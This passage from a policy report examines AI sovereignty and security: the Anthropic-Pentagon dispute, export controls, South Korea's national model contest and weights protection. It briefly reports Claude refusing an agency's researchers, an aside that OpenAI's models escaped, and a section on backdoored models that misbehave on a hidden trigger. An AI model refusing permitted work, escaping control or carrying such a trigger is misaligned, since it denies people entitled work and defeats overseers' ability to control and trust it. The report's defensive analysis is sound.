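The Commerce Department later lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The suspension had lasted about 18 days.

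A developer can prepare for such an order by recording which employees count as foreign nationals under the export rules, so that it can change their access within hours, and by deciding in advance which work would move to people who keep access. If 15 members of a 40-person team had to stop for 12 working days, the team would lose 180 person-days of work. Separating customers by nationality is much harder, because a service with hundreds of millions of users would have to check passports, and many requests come from other companies' software. National Law Review advises those companies to look for hidden connections too, such as a tool that automatically switches to the newest model.

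### What defence and classified work demands

A company that wants classified contracts in the United States needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it can be trusted with secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the company's sites, managers and owners. Key managers need personal clearances, which are normally open only to US citizens. Other staff need clearance before they see classified material, and the work must take place on approved premises.

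A company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get a security clearance until it reduces that influence to the government's satisfaction. If the foreign investor is minor, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified matters may be enough. In stricter cases, cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. A developer that raises billions from foreign funds should settle these arrangements before it signs, since an investor who has paid for influence may not want to give it up.

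Clearance also takes a long time. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude under FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, its highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These certifications mainly show that a cloud service can protect the government's data, and are much weaker evidence that the model's weights would be safe from an attack by a leading state.

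The Defense Department has used separate models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. They differ from the commercial service in ways that affect both security and safety:

- The commercial service can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model it has delivered.
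- To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model. The cloud provider and the department test each one before approving it for use.

This arrangement keeps military secrets from the developer but leaves the department to watch for misuse itself. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the fix has to wait for a new model and another round of tests.

Congress has begun to ask for security rules specific to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the US defence department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys. The framework has to address insider threats, tampering and theft, and the department is supposed to build it into procurement rules. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. Because the section applies to the department, the standards bind a developer only when they appear in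 regulations or in its contract.

### The dispute over permitted uses

The rules on what a customer may do with a model are separate from clearances and certifications. Anthropic's rules for the Defense Department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

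In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which extended the disagreement beyond GenAI.mil.

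#### Each side's case

The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its strongest evidence was a practical problem described by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

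Anthropic argued that its limits reflected what Claude could safely do. It thought the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also said that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so requiring use to be lawful was a poor safeguard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

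On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept or face either the supply-chain designation or use of the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger and use of the Act implies that it is indispensable.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

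#### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had used two laws.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
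| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling on free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The order responded to a refused contract term, not to Anthropic's advocacy |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found almost no support for the claim of sabotage. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also found that § 3252 did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already retreated from that broad ban, stating that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according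 to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Judge Lin (2026) had said in an earlier order in the case that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully move to other providers.

The appeals court in Washington read FASCSA more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority believed Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. The court accepted that the department had skipped required procedures before the designation, but considered the error harmless.

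Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

The San Francisco record makes this evidence look weaker. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The record also says that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection. If these are the incidents the appeals court relied on, neither shows that Claude Gov would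 fail in combat.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. But the department tests each new model before using it, which should catch many unwanted changes. Testing cannot rule out a rare refusal or a carefully hidden flaw, so the department's worry had some basis, but it applies to every company that trains a model to refuse some requests.

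The department had a better argument for needing some power to exclude Claude. It could stop buying from Anthropic directly, but other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, and an order under FASCSA can cover those subcontracts. This could justify excluding Claude from systems where a refusal would be dangerous, but not the government-wide ban, which also removed Claude from the housing finance regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

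#### Where the case stands

The FASCSA designation remains in force, while an injunction blocks the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (petition summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

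Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

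Until then, the order still applies to contractors. According to Mondaq, they need not remove Anthropic's products or certify their removal unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to find out where they use Claude, directly or through suppliers, before they receive such an instruction.

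Other developers can avoid part of this dispute by negotiating earlier. The two sides should agree in the contract on forbidden uses before the military builds a model into its systems, and any exceptions should have conditions that a commander can check without contacting the company. The developer should also test the government version on the customer's real tasks, so that both sides discover unexpected refusals before an operation. These steps would have removed some of the arguments about reliability, but they would not have resolved the disagreement over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

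### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

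The auditor could be the most useful part, because state laws leave wide gaps in what outsiders may inspect. An auditor with access to the systems that hold model weights could fill some of those gaps. But an audit would add little to what SB 53 already requires if the company chose its own auditor and limited the review to written policies.

Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An intelligence chief is well placed to warn companies about foreign spies, but it is less clear that he can judge those companies impartially, because the intelligence agencies also buy their models.

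The different instruments depend little on one another. Anthropic, for example, entered a voluntary accord with the president one day before the deadline for the Pentagon to end all work with the company.

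## Building a model under sovereignty requirements

The Pentagon can use American law to put pressure on American developers, but most governments have no such power over the companies whose models they use. They therefore look for ways to keep AI running if a foreign supplier or its government withdraws access. How well this works depends on which parts of the system they control.

### Who could switch it off?

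A government can check how exposed it is by working out, for each layer of an AI system, who could cut off access to that layer and how long the system would keep running afterwards. The times in the table are rough estimates for a model already in use.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | How long the system would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The manufacturer or its government, by stopping sales and repairs | Years, with less and less spare capacity |
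| Data centre | Its owner or the electricity supplier | Minutes to days, depending on backup power |
| Data | Publishers and data suppliers | Indefinitely, but the next model may be worse |
| Weights | Whoever hosts them or holds the key to decrypt them | Not at all if a foreign company does; indefinitely if the state has a usable copy |
| Staff | A foreign employer, or specialists who leave | Until a fault that nobody left can repair, perhaps weeks |
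| Legal jurisdiction | A government or court that can give the operator orders | Hours |
| Updates | The developer | Months or years, with growing gaps in security and ability |

A system can run independently only as long as its most fragile layer can. Suppose a ministry runs a foreign model in its own data centre with its own staff. If the developer can withdraw the key that unlocks the weights, and the developer's government can order it to do so, the ministry may lose the use of the model within hours of such an order.

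The American order of June 2026 acted through the jurisdiction layer. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, so customers lost more access than the order demanded. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers who had prepared could switch to an older model.

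IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic harm in Europe, because the two models had only just come out and probably no company had built its whole business on them. The timing was partly luck, and the same order a year later could have stopped many more services.

Keeping a system running is also easier than keeping up with frontier models. In a statement published by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argued that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during geopolitical conflicts, and does not require self-sufficiency. A two-year-old model that still processes tax forms meets this definition, but it may be much less useful to a cyber-defence team facing attackers with newer models.

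### Four routes

| Route | Control gained | Cost | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | Weights, choice of training data, licence and release date | Tens of millions of dollars for a good model, billions to attempt the frontier | Usually a lot compared with the best closed models |
| Adapt an open-weight model | A copy nobody can recall, but no say over later versions | Low to moderate | The gap between open and closed models, perhaps less in the local language |
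| Run a foreign closed model in a domestic data centre | Data stay at home; continued use depends on the contract and the keys | Fees, a secure site and specialist staff | Little at first, more if updates stop |
| Share a model among allied states | A vote for every partner, full control only for those with a copy | High, but divided | Depends on how much the partners pool and how quickly they agree |

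Training a model from scratch can cost less than many people assume. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) estimate in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, used about $15 million worth of computing to develop its Motif 3 model, including experiments. They rank Motif 3 above the best American open-weight models. The estimate excludes salaries and data, however, and the model was still well behind the best closed models.

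This route also depends on foreign chips. South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but Kan and colleagues judge that its chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind Nvidia and AMD in scale and software.

Adapting an open-weight model gives a state most of the practical independence for much less money. The main remaining risk is that a developer that publishes one model may keep the next one private. Licences can also restrict use. Kan and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Businesses that sell access to models and make more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement to offer it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several providers of its own because nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights.

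A closed model in a domestic data centre is more capable, and a customer can obtain substantial control over it. Under the Pentagon's terms for Claude Gov, for example, Anthropic cannot change the model or shut it down after delivery. A foreign government would want the same terms, but the US government could forbid the delivery or later updates. Röttger's proposal to back contracts with data-centre investment and trade threats could make the US government more hesitant to do so, but only if American officials feared the retaliation more than they feared foreigners using the model, and in June they made no exception for allies.

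Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment" for European AI, referring to the aircraft maker that several countries built up together. By pooling funds, five states could pay for a $3.5 billion project with $700 million each. They would have to agree on where to put the machines, which languages to favour and what happens if one of them leaves. If only one state holds the weights, the others will still depend on a foreign supplier, though a European rather than an American one.

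### South Korea's contest and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can build on. The target was at least 95 per cent of the leading global models' performance. The government chose five teams from 15 applicants and planned to eliminate one about every six months until two were left. Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data.

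The call for applications defined an independent model as one that a Korean team had designed and pretrained itself, without licensing problems involving other companies' models, according to Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판*. In January 2026 the science ministry excluded Naver Cloud under this definition, although its scores put it among the top four. Naver had used encoders from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, with their weights unchanged, to turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. The vice minister said in the ministry's briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, that teams could use open-source designs but had to train the weights themselves from scratch.

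The ministry had serious reasons for restricting borrowed weights. Developers who use them don't know how they were trained, and a foreign owner may change the licence for later versions. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports the opposing view that using ready-made encoders is standard practice and that training large ones from scratch takes data, time and computing power that few companies can spare. Some critics also doubted that the ministry would have been so strict about an American component.

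Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University thought the important issue was whether legal or proprietary limits could compromise independent use. Naver would probably have met that standard. According to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*, the Qwen version Naver used has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while a larger version requires permission above 100 million monthly users. Naver said it had comparable technology of its own and could switch to it.

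The layer test also favours Naver on continued operation, because Alibaba could not switch off an encoder stored on Naver's servers. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a way to build skill in training models, which a country needs when foreign developers stop publishing theirs. A government that wants teams to build this skill should say so before they begin. Finejin notes that some in the industry thought the July 2025 guidelines did not explicitly require training from scratch, though the ministry said Naver never asked.

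#### The best-scoring model goes out

Motif took the vacant place, and the ministry judged four models in August 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best Korean model was 16 points behind the world's leader, down from 19 points in the first round, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다*. Together with the scores in Lee, this gap implies a top score of 63.

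| Team and model | Index score | Points behind the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47 | 16 | Eliminated |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | 26 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 28 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 32 | Advanced |

A target of 95 per cent of the leading score would have required about 60 points. The ministry's claim that the gap had narrowed depends on the model it eliminated the same day. The best remaining model was 26 points behind.

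Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points under the scoring formula. The ministry said that Motif was weaker in usability, which is a reasonable concern for a model meant for public services. But Kan and colleagues report that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have favoured a famous brand. The ministry also did not publish each team's detailed scores, which makes its explanation hard to check.

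#### A second, larger project

At the end of September, the government was reviewing the contest and considering a separate company for frontier AI, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that industry doesn't need a massive frontier model for everything and should weigh cost, speed, security and specialisation. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker and one of several critics, pointed out that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and said that Korea lacked a strategy.

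Bae is right about many everyday tasks, but that is also why a percentage of frontier performance is a poor target. A government that wants a model for hospitals should measure it on hospital work. Han's criticism is also fair, since the target was always likely to move during a fixed two-year contest.

The new project has a budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), ten times the contest's. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. The state plans to take equity, and companies must match its investment. The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry expects to choose the contest's two finalists, which may join it. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob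 of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little reason to continue the contest.

The latest results are better, but they come from LG's own tests of its model. In November, LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, which scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, a test of automating office software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.9 and GLM 5.3 scored 71.6, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). Both rivals are Chinese open-weight models, so the comparison does not measure the gap between K-EXAONE 2.5 and the best closed models.

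SK Telecom, Kakao and KT plan to launch free public services that run on Korean models on 15 December 2026. Bae said the project had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign versions, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Public use will be a better test than that percentage. Kakao did not make the contest's original shortlist, so the country still benefits from companies that the ministry rejected.

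### Switzerland, Mistral and Singapore

Switzerland's Apertus is a smaller project that puts openness ahead of performance. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one from scratch on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the publicly funded Alps supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens. At release it roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, then over a year old, on general knowledge but was weaker at mathematics and programming.

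Apertus is therefore a poor replacement for a frontier model. Its strength is that outsiders can inspect how it was made, because the universities published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data along with the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many supposedly open developers withhold these parts, so users cannot reproduce their models.

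Mistral, a private French company, has had much more money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Three months later it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen nevertheless says Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and blames a shortage of large data centres and electricity for Europe's wider difficulty. His view of Mistral fits the August index, in which all four Korean models scored 31 or more and beat the main European ones, according to OhmyNews. Europe's best model was therefore more than 30 points behind the leader.

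The comparison with Motif suggests that money alone does not explain Mistral's position. But one index cannot show how well each model works in French or German, which may matter more to a European ministry.

Singapore chose the cheaper option of adapting existing models. In 2023 its government announced a S$70 million programme for language models suited to South-East Asia. The national AI programme trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch, then based later ones on open-weight models from Meta, Google and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Entries in the Korean contest could not have done this. Each change of base model gave Singapore a much stronger starting point, and it avoided depending on one developer because it could reuse its regional training data with the next model.

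### What developers have to do differently

Sovereignty rules affect the training data first. The Korean government paid for books, news and broadcasts, mostly from Korean companies, and shared this material among the teams. Apertus's developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the data was first collected. These choices reduce legal disputes and improve coverage of local subjects, but they may leave less programming and scientific text for training.

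When training time is limited, each language added to a model leaves less time for the others. About 40 per cent of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English, covering more than 1,000 of them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that SK Telecom's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, began with only five languages. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether the model should converse fluently in a small language or only translate it accurately, which takes less data.

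The Korean ministry used Naver's own technical report as evidence when it excluded the company, which gives later teams a reason to disclose less. Inspectors could reduce that incentive by examining copies of the weights saved throughout training, including at the start. If the earliest copy already resembles a foreign model, the team did not begin with fresh weights, whatever its report says.

Hosting rules can also give competitors power over each other. In the first Korean round, the state rented chips from two of the competing teams, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three to use. A government that does this needs a contract that forbids the host from looking at a rival's data or delaying the rival's work.

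A ban on foreign components makes staff rebuild ordinary parts. Suppose training an encoder takes ten engineers four months, while adapting a published one takes two engineers one month. The ban then adds 38 engineer-months of work, time a small team might otherwise spend improving the model in the national language. After the Naver dispute, the ministry planned to score teams by how much of the training they did themselves, which is better than excluding a whole model over one part.

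### Hidden tampering

Adapting a model changes only part of its behaviour. If the original developer, or someone who got into its systems, trained the model to misbehave on a secret cue, the flaw may survive. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write unsafe code when a prompt mentioned a certain year, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Testing is unlikely to find such a flaw because the tester would have to guess the cue.

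Developers who train a model from scratch know what data they used, which helps them understand its behavior, but nobody can fully explain a large model's answers. Weekly Kyunghyang quotes Lee Seung-hyun, vice-president of the AI company 42Maru, who overstates the benefit by arguing that these developers can explain how a model reaches its answers and trace its errors. Outsiders can also plant doctored text on the public websites from which a national team collects data, and a team that trains on another model's outputs may copy some of that model's faults.

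Accidental damage is probably more common than sabotage. Özcan and colleagues warn that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A state that adapts a foreign model can reduce both risks in several ways:

- It checks that the downloaded file matches the developer's published fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. This detects later changes but not flaws the developer put there.
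- It repeats the same safety tests before and after adaptation.
- It gives the model only the access it needs, so that a model that summarises medical letters cannot also change patient records.
- It compares a sample of answers with those of a model from an unrelated developer, and has people examine the differences.

None of these measures proves that a model is clean. A defence ministry might reasonably train a model from scratch for a system that controls weapons and still use an adapted model to draft letters.

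### Where sovereignty and security conflict

Allies that share a model have to weigh independence against the risk of theft. If five states each hold a copy of the weights, all five sites have to reach the security level the model requires. If only one state holds a copy, only its site has to reach that level, but it can cut off the other four. The allies could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that unlocking them takes any three of the five states. This hinders a thief at one site or a partner acting alone, but a state cannot restart the model if three of the others refuse to help.

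Publishing the weights gives every ally a copy that it doesn't have to keep secret, but the developer can then control how others use the model only through the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

South Korea has not always been clear about which aim comes first. Contestants have to publish their models, yet Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers feared Motif's technology could leave the country through foreign investors. They call this fear puzzling, and it is for the published weights, but investors might still gain access to unpublished know-how, such as which experiments failed.

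The conflict will become harder to avoid in the new frontier project, which the ministry has justified partly by cybersecurity threats. A model that can find serious software flaws would help attackers if its developers published it. If they keep it private, they will have to protect it from foreign states, and teams that normally publish their weights may have little practice at that. The announced spending on chips and data accounts for the full 4.7 trillion won, so unless the plan changes, money for security would have to come from the companies' matching funds or another budget.

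### A worked example

Suppose a state of 12 million people has $400 million to spend over four years. Its hospitals and tax offices need a model for daily work with confidential documents in the national language. Its cyber-defence agency needs the most capable model it can get.

The state could afford to train from scratch. If each model cost $60 million including staff and data, four models, one a year, would cost $240 million and leave $160 million to run them. But even Motif 3 ranked only about sixth among open-weight models in August 2026, so the state would probably pay a lot for a model weaker than ones it could download. It decides to adapt an open-weight model for essential services and rent a foreign closed model for the hardest work.

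| Item | Four-year budget |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers at two domestic sites | $200 million |
| Staff and local-language data for adaptation | $60 million |
| Testing and security | $40 million |
| Foreign closed model | $60 million |
| Reserve for changing models or suppliers | $40 million |

South Korea's budget is about $290,000 per Vera Rubin chip, presumably including servers and other equipment. At that price, $200 million would buy about 690 chips.

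If the foreign supplier cuts off access without notice, hospitals and tax offices carry on, because their model, data and staff are in the country. The cyber-defence agency switches to the adapted model. If the closed model completed 850 of the agency's 1,000 weekly tasks and the adapted one completes 600, the agency completes 250 fewer tasks a week, or about 640 fewer over an 18-day interruption like the one in June 2026. The agency should rehearse the switch, because software written for one model often fails with another.

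If the open-weight developer stops publishing models, the state can still run the copy it has, and it uses the reserve to adapt another developer's model with the same local data and tests. If every major developer stops, the plan fails slowly. To guard against this, the state should have a few of its engineers practise training small models from scratch, so that it has expertise to offer an allied project.

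A ban on chip sales takes longer to disrupt services. Assume that services initially use 60 per cent of the 690 chips, that demand grows by 20 per cent a year and that 5 per cent of the chips fail each year. After two years, 623 chips work and the services need 596. After three years, 592 work and the services need 715. The state therefore has a little over two years to find another supplier, run its models on fewer chips or decide which services to ration.

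The most dangerous case is when a single government can cut off both the chips and the closed model. The state can partly protect itself by choosing an open-weight model from a different country, but it then has to take the risk of tampering more seriously. It would also need to reconsider its choice if the cyber-defence agency could not do its job with the adapted model. A closed model at a domestic site, on terms like the Pentagon's, would then be worth more than further improving the hospital service, provided the supplier's government allowed the delivery and the state could guard the weights.

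## Deciding how far the state should direct development

South Korea used a contest to create national developers. The United States already has the leading companies, so its government has to decide how much of their work to direct. The choice also matters because a rival country may react very differently to an American state project than to a private one.

### Four arrangements

The least intrusive arrangement leaves security decisions to companies, within general law. The White House Accord, under which companies police themselves, comes close. The main advantage is that the engineers who run a system know its weak points and can change a control in a day, while an agency may take a year to change a rule. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives a different reason not to direct development. It recommends that the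 government make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) or restrict its pace.

Another option is a bargain in which companies meet a state security standard and get help in return. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues for standards that become stricter as models become more capable and that cover unreleased models, just as a biological laboratory has to follow safety rules even if it sells nothing. The government would share warnings about foreign hackers, simulate attacks by states and help companies install SL5 protections. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress would have the government develop the necessary tools first and decide later whether to make companies use them.

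The state could also run or command a central project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose this as an attempt to monopolise superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

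Finally, several states could share control, either by building a model together or by limiting what each may build alone. A joint laboratory is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics centre. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier development whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. David Abecassis discusses this call in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and suggests limits on advanced chipmaking or on large concentrations of chips, which other states could monitor more easily than research.

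### The argument for state direction

Advocates of a larger state role argue that advanced models will determine national power, that companies spend too little on protecting them, and that only a state can protect them from other states.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the claim about national power. They expect a decisive lead to come from "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A state that reached this stage first might develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them and eventually undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

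Nuclear weapons are also the best reason to doubt this claim. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Jackson (2026) gives another reason in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so the country with the best model may not gain the most.

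Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier companies are planning for recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This is a good reason to protect models and prepare for recursion, but a much weaker reason to hurry, because Hendrycks and Khoja also consider recursion a plausible way to lose control of AI altogether.

The claim about underinvestment is easier to defend. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a company's model for use in wartime. The flaw does not affect peacetime profits, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. AI Frontiers adds that repairs to shared open-source software help every developer, which tempts each one to wait for someone else to pay. If a repair costs $10 million and saves each of five companies $4 million, they save $20 million in total, but none would pay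 for it alone.

In 2025 Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for some models that could help cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for promising no specific security measures at a similar threshold. Companies can fairly say that they now do more, since Anthropic's hardening effort and OpenAI's two pauses came later. But OpenAI paused after its own models escaped, which also threatened its reputation, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company will accept losses to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

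The state can still correct underinvestment in security without running a central project. If a standard binds every domestic developer, none of them has to fear losing ground to a careless domestic competitor, and a subsidy can pay for work that benefits them all. Neither measure binds foreign developers, but a central project would not bind them either.

Only a state can provide some of the defences needed against other states. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has recruited someone at a supplier, which a company has no lawful way to find out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could get government help with vetting staff through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation.

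States also fail at security. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could keep AI secrets from a superpower, and someone working for the US government exposed access to xAI's models in 2025. One reply is that imperfect defences still help, because a state that needs several years and a billion dollars to steal one model will steal fewer of them. This supports having the agencies help companies with security without taking command of the research. Justifying a central project would also require an argument that the government would develop AI better than companies do.

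### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo details what the government could do as its part of the bargain. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate the work over two to three years.

| Area | What the government would do | Why companies need help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share anti-tamper technology, fund more secure chips, trace components to their suppliers and perhaps stockpile critical ones | The government has kept some of the technology secret |
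| Software | Spread methods for auditing code, and fund tools that replace unsafe programs or prove mathematically that they behave correctly | A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines |
| Staff | Develop screening for sensitive jobs, with exceptions to employment law if necessary, and set up channels for reporting threats | The law limits private background checks |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots that only run finished models, then build full-scale SL5 data centres | No existing site can both fully use frontier models and defend them against the strongest states |
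| Testing | Have the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months | Private testers cannot use the methods of a leading intelligence service |

Nevo estimates that the full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no total for the sprint and does not separate the cost of chips from the cost of security. Developers would have to buy chips anyway, so the extra cost of SL5 could be a small part of that estimate or most of it.

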